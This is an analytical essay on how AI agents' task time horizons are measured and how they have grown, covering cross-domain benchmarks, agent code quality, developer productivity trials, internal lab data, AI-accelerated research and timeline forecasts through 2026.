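The evidence is strong that horizons have grown exponentially on tasks like METR's, with a doubling time of months rather than years. Witkin went too far in a reply to readers of the website Transformer, saying that the errors are too large for the chart to show how fast AI is improving at software engineering and that it therefore should not change anyone's views at all. To turn a doubling time of seven months into 14, a task recorded as 16 hours would have to take the right specialist about half an hour, while one-minute tasks still took a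 minute. The evidence is weaker on whether growth sped up recently, and Moss found that four different growth curves fit the data equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

The horizon measured for any one model, in hours, is the least reliable part. If horizons double every 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. Kwa considers it pointless to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

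## Other fields and real work

METR estimated its time horizons from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that have exact instructions and automatic scoring, and most paid work lacks both. Since 2025, researchers have estimated horizons in other fields, asked professionals to judge work that had already passed its tests, and tracked what happens when staff at AI companies give real jobs to agents. The results differ enormously, partly because the studies measure success and human time differently.

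### Horizons outside software

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR applied its method to existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming, computer use, video, robotics and driving. Few of them had measured human times for every task, and some gave only an overall score for each model. METR therefore estimated how long the tasks take people and calculated the horizon that would produce each published score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people a minute and the other half take an hour. A model that scores 50% overall then has a horizon of about eight minutes, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

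| Kind of task | Best 50% horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance system) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

The time a task takes people is a poor common scale for skills that are hard for people and models for different reasons. Finding a button and dragging a slider takes a person seconds because human vision is so good. An agent in 2025 had to work out the button's position from a screenshot, click, and take another screenshot to check whether the click had landed. METR also suspected that poor tools were lowering the computer-use scores. A contest problem may take a talented student an hour, but it fits in a few lines of text and has an answer that software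 can check, so developers can train models on thousands like it.

In some fields, the length of a task hardly matters. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but each question may concern only a single scene, and METR doubted that a time horizon was the right measure for video questions. The levels in the table are well over a year old, and models have become much better at using computers since then.

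Cybersecurity is closer to METR's own tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided had grown from under ten minutes of expert time in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. This is close to the seven months in METR's original paper and mildly supports the trend, because the institute used its own tasks and experts.

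For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Matthias Mertens and colleagues tested models on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People who work in those occupations judged the output in over 17,000 evaluations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people three to four hours. By the third quarter of 2025 the rate was about 65%.

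METR's horizons for the models released in that first quarter were 9 minutes for GPT-4o and 18 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure from Mertens and colleagues is more than ten times as long, which is odd if models are strongest at software. Much of the difference must come from how success was judged. The workers judged whether a piece of writing or analysis was good enough to use, and a three-hour report can be good enough even with a weak paragraph, whereas one wrong line can make a program fail.

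Success also fell much more slowly with task length than it does on METR's tasks, which makes a horizon hard to interpret. Going from 50% to 65% raises the log-odds of success by about 0.62. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, where each doubling of length lowers the log-odds by 0.565, that gain would slightly more than double the horizon. If each doubling lowered the log-odds by only 0.1, the same gain would lengthen the horizon more than seventyfold. The success rate is therefore a better measure for work of this kind, and Mertens and colleagues project that it will reach 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, at a minimally sufficient standard.

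### Messier tasks and stricter judges

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much the tidiness of METR's tasks matters. They listed 16 features of messy work, such as mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the agent works, and information the agent has to find. They gave each of their longer tasks one point for every feature it had. The average was about 3 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

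Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. Models improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign that progress stalled on messy work. But the messier tasks were messy only by the standards of a test suite. If each additional messy feature kept lowering the success rate by eight points, the rate for a research paper would be at least 50 points lower than for a typical task, and nobody knows whether the effect keeps adding up that far outside the data.

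The tests used for automatic scoring check only part of what a programmer wants. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but when METR's reviewers read the code as a maintainer would, they found none of it ready to merge. The usual faults were thin test coverage, missing documentation, and formatting or quality below the project's standard. Fixing a solution that had passed the tests would have taken a person about 26 minutes on average, roughly a third of the time the whole task took an experienced developer.

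So the agent had done something useful, even though it would score zero if only work that was ready to merge counted. That study covered only eighteen tasks and one early-2025 model, and METR followed it with a larger one in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes written by agents. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests.

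That estimate already adjusts for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of these. Without the adjustment, the agents would look even worse. The agents also had only one try, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after a critical review and resubmit it, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. But the result does show that a SWE-bench score of 80% doesn't mean 80% of an agent's repairs would be usable. The agents came from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better.

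### A trial with working developers

The best-known experiment on whether an agent's output saves people time is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 jobs they meant to do on projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each job, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The jobs took around two hours each.

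The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The result surprised many people because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a measured horizon of about an hour at the time. It is less surprising given that METR's human times come from newcomers, who were 5 to 18 times slower than the staff on METR's own software. These developers, like METR's staff, knew their code so well that explaining a job to a model, waiting for the answer, checking it and often discarding it could easily take longer than doing the job themselves. The projects were also large and mature, with unwritten standards of the kind that the maintainers later enforced. None of this applies directly to a developer who is new to a project or who uses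 the agents of late 2026.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published an update on 24 February 2026. Ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

By then METR no longer trusted the design. Some developers wouldn't join a study that might make them work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If agents cut half of a developer's tasks from two hours to 30 minutes and made no difference to the rest, but she submitted only the rest, the trial would show no time saved, however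 carefully METR randomised the tasks.

Timing the work had also become difficult, because a developer who starts three agents and answers email while they run has no obvious number of hours to report for each job. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data weak evidence of how much. The failure of the design is some evidence that the tools help, since people seldom turn down paid work to keep a tool that slows them down. But the developers in the original trial also liked the tools, and they were wrong about the time they saved.

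### Data from inside the laboratories

AI companies can observe how agents perform on real work. OpenAI published data of this kind in September and November 2026. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a researcher's task without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
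|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent's success depends on the kind of work at least as much as on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but on 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run and serve models. Watching a run means comparing readings with known signs of trouble. Code that serves models has to be fast as well as correct, and fit into a large system that other people are changing.

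In OpenAI's September post, an AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded, and the company left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. This could make the figures too high or too low. The post's "unassisted" measure excludes over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the preceding six months, because a person intervened at least once. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work counts as a failure on this measure, even though it may have saved someone most of the day.

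The same post reports other signs that don't depend on a classifier. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But high-level planning remained a tiny share of what researchers used agents for.

Google DeepMind released internal data alongside its model Gemini 4 Argon in October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Agents made the other 12% or so on their own. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's because it covers changes of every size, not tasks of a given length.

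Another measure is the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, meaning that it does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The measure weights tasks by human time, and some of the ratings behind it come from Claude. Outsiders can check little of this. METR studied Anthropic's research in the autumn, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

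### Is the real horizon thirty times shorter?

Naam converted the OpenAI and Google data into time horizons and compared them with the benchmark trend. He reasonably used an 80% success rate, since few people can rely on a model that fails half the time. For the same models, the horizon extrapolated from METR's chart was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he put the extrapolated horizon at 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

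Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks selecting for cut-and-dried tasks, since those are the ones a program can score. The maintainer study and the messiness result both support this explanation, but they don't settle how large the gap is.

Naam reconstructed the benchmark side of the comparison himself, without a direct measurement from METR. He started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, and converted that number into hours. METR's own results allow a rough check. On its January suite, the 80% horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were between 13% and 20% of their 50% horizons. If the best public models of this autumn have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, their 80% horizon should be about five to eight hours. Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 imply a little over six hours, which is within that range. His figure of 26.7 hours would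 require a 50% horizon of at least 130 hours, which is hard to reconcile with what METR has found since, so the ratios of 133 and 177 look too high.

The choice of success rate also does a lot of the work. Drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at the middle of their time bands on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
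|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are extrapolations, since neither band contains a task shorter than two hours, but the October figure is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The 80% horizon barely grew in seven months, which matches the slow growth Naam sees. The horizon at 50% doubled in about five months, a little slower than METR's trend. Its gap to a 40-hour horizon is about eighteenfold, roughly half of what Naam found at 80%.

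An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could have finished. A researcher may ask for an experiment that can't work, cancel it halfway, or forget to give the agent access to the data. METR screens such tasks out of its suite, but nobody does this for requests at work. The next table shows what an observer would measure for an imaginary model with an eight-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope if some share of its tasks were impossible.

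| Impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 88 minutes |
| 10% | 6.1 hours | 37 minutes |
| 15% | 5.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 20% | 4.3 hours | None |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of more than five, and at 20% the model can't reach 80% success on tasks of any length. Naam answers this objection, among others, in an addendum. How much of the gap impossible tasks explain depends on their share, which neither company is known to have measured, though it is unlikely to be zero.

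Staff also choose what to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in those choices may have affected its trend. If researchers have learned which jobs agents handle well, the rise from 23% to 46% overstates the agents' improvement. If they now hand over harder four-hour jobs than they did in March, the rise understates that improvement. The second possibility fits OpenAI's September post, which describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer work over the year. It would also make agents' progress look slower than it was, and Naam infers slow progress from the data.

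Finally, the two sources may measure human time differently. METR uses the time a newcomer needs. If OpenAI uses the time of a researcher who knows the company's code, its figure for the same job would be much lower. In METR's comparison, which covered only four repair jobs, newcomers took at least five times as long as its own staff. Even a factor of five would reduce an eighteenfold gap to less than fourfold.

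Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can be left alone with a week of ordinary research. In OpenAI's own figures, agents fail two thirds of tasks that take a person about a day or somewhat less. But Naam's multiple of thirty or more combines the effect of messy real work with the effects of impossible requests, a demanding success rate and a different way of measuring time. The claim that the gap widens every month rests mostly on the 80% horizon, where the data are weakest. It also covers only two companies, as he acknowledges when he complains that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

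### Judgement

Some research work cannot be checked by a test even in principle, and the evidence on how well models do it is thin and contradictory. For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's staff then scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move to more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

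A month earlier, Jaffe and Sherburn had reported nearly the opposite in *TasteVal* (October 2026), which tests how well a model chooses experiments. Its eight open-ended AI research problems each require the model to decide repeatedly what to try next and what to conclude from the results. A fixed coding agent carries out the experiments, so the model's programming skill doesn't affect its score. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts, meaning it needed about 43% of the computation to get equally far. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

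Eight problems is a small sample, but beating the best human attempt on each is a demanding standard, so the result is hard to dismiss. The two tests probably measure different things under the name of judgement. TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, and the result of each experiment shows whether the last decision was a good one. A model can learn from that within the run, and developers can train on similar problems. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, and no experiment shows whether that decision was a good one. METR's staff were also looking for something they didn't already have.

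A count of useful designs also can't show progress until the first success. Models may have gone from hopeless to nearly useful over the past year and would still have scored zero throughout. Todd (2026) similarly argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly. He thinks research taste and conceptual reasoning may be advancing more slowly than other skills, but still fast, partly because being checkable is a matter of degree. A research idea does eventually get tested, but it takes months instead of seconds. TasteVal's trend supports his view for choosing experiments, though there is no trend to cite yet for choosing problems.

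OpenAI's researchers gave a mixed account of their own agents. In interviews for the November report, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they said people had come up with them. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than the agents at coming up with ideas.

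## What drives the trend and where it leads

Between February 2019 and September 2026, the best models' 50% horizon grew from about two seconds to about a working week. That is roughly 16 doublings, or one every five to six months. Developers used far more computation, found better algorithms and added large amounts of reinforcement learning. Lately AI has also done a growing share of the research. How long the growth lasts depends partly on which of these contributed most.

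### From computation to a longer horizon

Fogelson and colleagues show how steady growth in computation could make the horizon grow exponentially. They start from the compounding-error formula, in which n₅₀ is the number of steps at 50% success and ε is the error rate per step:

n₅₀ ≈ 0.69 / ε

The error rate typically falls as a power of C, the computation used for training:

ε = k C^−α

Here k and α are constants, and a larger α means that extra computation reduces errors faster. Combining the two formulas makes the horizon proportional to C^α. If developers multiply C by a factor g every year, the horizon after t years is:

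n₅₀(t) = n₅₀(0) × g^(αt)

The horizon therefore grows by the same factor every year, and its doubling time is constant:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / (α ln g)

If doubling the computation halves the error rate (α = 1) and computation grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every six months, which is close to what METR has measured.

But Fogelson and colleagues' figure of 90 times as much computation to halve the error rate makes α only about 0.15. With computation growing fourfold a year, the horizon would double only about every 39 months. A seven-month doubling time would require computation to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. Better algorithms make computation more effective, but closing the gap would take a more than 500-fold improvement every year.

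Data on real models give a much higher value of α. Fogelson and colleagues cite Whitfill and others (2025), who found a power law between horizons and training computation, although some of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores rather than measured directly. Both quantities had grown by a factor of three to four each year, which puts α near 1. But any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will fit a power law, however they are related. The historical α therefore includes the effect of everything else that improved while computation was growing. The derivation gives a good reason to expect exponential growth, but pretraining computation alone doesn't explain its speed.

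### Better algorithms and reinforcement learning

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, he has access to figures that outsiders have to guess. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

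In the formula above, a better algorithm can act as a multiplier on C or raise α. Raising α helps the largest training runs most, and Fogelson and colleagues cite research suggesting that much of the algorithmic progress has come from raising it.

Kaplan's post also contains evidence about reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is a model's average penalty for wrong predictions at the end of pretraining, so post-training doesn't affect it. The table combines the losses and capability scores reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) with METR's horizons from its original task suite. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the losses are comparable only within a company.

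| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 94 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version ("3.6") | | 133 | 29 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 59 minutes |

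o1 was no better than GPT-4o at predicting text, but its horizon was four times as long. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 and still scored 12 points lower. Kaplan chose these examples to show that loss is an incomplete measure, so they aren't a random sample. They do show that horizons can grow severalfold with almost no change in pretraining loss.

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much, though not necessarily all, of the difference, because o1 and o3 also use more computation when they answer. However, Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing returns on METR's horizon as models use more computation on each task.

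### AI's help with AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded this to about twofold and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

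METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of data or computation. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

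The twofold figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

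METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

Google DeepMind had reached a different conclusion about its own work a few weeks earlier.

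| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2026 | October 2026 |
| Who made the assessment | METR, using internal data | The company |
| Pace of progress | About twice the earlier rate | Steady, with no significant speed-up |
| Explanation offered | Mostly AI's help with research | More computation and organisational investment, for one model that scored above the trend |

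On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

The two statements can both be true, even though this sounds like a reversal. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's help might keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The companies may also differ in how much they have automated. The October report is better evidence about DeepMind's pace because it relies on an index the company had tracked over time.

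Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of overall progress would mean researchers themselves had sped up far more than twofold. Capabilities depend on training computation and on algorithms. If each supplies half of the growth and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the required algorithmic speedup at two to three times.

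Researchers also need computation for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(experiments × labour)

Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast without extra experiments takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

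Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The agreement adds little support for that estimate, because such self-reports can be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and people's poor ability to answer such questions. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

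Time horizons don't yet show the acceleration, since they grew at about the same pace in 2026 as in 2024 and 2025. But the estimates are rough, and METR's assessment of Anthropic included models the company hadn't released.

### Three views of the future curve

The simplest expectation is that growth will stay exponential. The trend has held since 2019, even though developers switched partway through from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning as their main way of improving models. If a new method tends to arrive as the old one weakens, the trend can continue for longer than any single method could sustain it.

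A second group expects growth to speed up, for one of two reasons. The first is that very long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't. Cotra argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each action depends on the one before. A month of work usually divides into parts, and a years-long project nearly always does. Agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks might then handle projects of any size, with some planning and assigning work to the others. The horizon would grow enormously without any major new ability.

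Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into separate tasks will fully work. People on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so that workers don't need that understanding might itself take two months. In the browser and compiler projects, agents working in parallel often duplicated or broke one another's work, which supports her doubt.

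The other reason is that if AI speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further. This feedback compounds only if AI's contribution grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. METR's assessment covers one year at one company, which is too little to show compounding.

The first argument for a slowdown is financial. Fogelson and colleagues point out that computation can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it, as it has so far. Under their formula, if computation grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, the doubling time would be twice as long.

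Gains from reinforcement learning may also run out, because it began as a small part of training computation. If it uses 1% of a model's training computation, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning only doubles the total, but another hundredfold increase raises the total about fiftyfold. By this reasoning, the fast growth since 2024 was a temporary boost, and the doubling time should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure was 3.6 months, so there is no sign of that slowdown yet.

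### From 16 hours to a working month

METR considered 16 hours the longest horizon its January suite could measure reliably. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings between them is:

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.38

Reaching a month-long horizon takes about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 24 if it doubles every seven. If the best models already had a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, only about two doublings remained, and models would reach a month-long horizon in spring 2027 at the faster rate or late 2027 at the slower one.

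The next table adds two curves on which the first doubling takes 3.6 months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before on one curve and 10% more on the other. A working year here means 2,000 hours.

| Growth from a 16-hour horizon | Time to a working month | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 11 months | 19 months |
| Constant, 3.6 months | 12 months | 25 months |
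| Each doubling 10% longer | 14 months | 34 months |
| Constant, 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

The first three curves reach a horizon of one working month at nearly the same time, so models reaching it on schedule would not show which curve is right. The curves reach a working year more than a year apart. On the first curve, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months.

These dates assume that the starting figure is correct. If it is twice the true value, every date should be at least a few months later. The dates are also for a 50% success rate. On METR's January suite, recent models' 80% horizons were about a sixth as long as their 50% horizons, so 80% success on month-long tasks would come about nine months later at the constant faster rate and 18 months later at the slower one.

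The projection also assumes that month-long tasks resemble METR's shorter ones. It does not predict when models could do jobs that depend on other people and changing goals.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that, if their trend held and applied to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, as their trend implied, they would have reached about three hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its range was 5.3 hours. Another METR report, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, said that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. That forecast is too imprecise for events so far to have tested it.

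*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, instead overestimated horizons. It suggested that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could complete software tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. One curve that fits this description starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, doubles in the first four months, and takes 15% less time for each later doubling. It reaches roughly 40 hours in September 2026, when the best public models' 80% horizon was probably between five and eight hours. The scenario described a company's unreleased models, so the real gap may be smaller.

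In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. The 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, and she added a little because growth might have sped up. Within two months she judged this forecast too low, partly because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though it solved only four of them reliably. Her new guess was over 100 hours. At the recent pace, a 40-hour horizon in September would grow to about 80 hours by the end of December, so her second forecast may turn out somewhat high.

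The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts repeatedly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Together with other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group wanted a better basis for its forecasts than time horizons because, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains, nobody knows what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

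METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

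Their methods mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they aren't independent, because several start from METR's estimate and others extrapolate figures that Anthropic or its staff reported. If Anthropic's true speed-up is 1.3, the low end of what METR considered unsurprising, and AI causes 80% of the increase, then AI's effect is only about 1.24. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so an effect of that size would leave little reason for such a large revision.

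Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks shorter forecasts are justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
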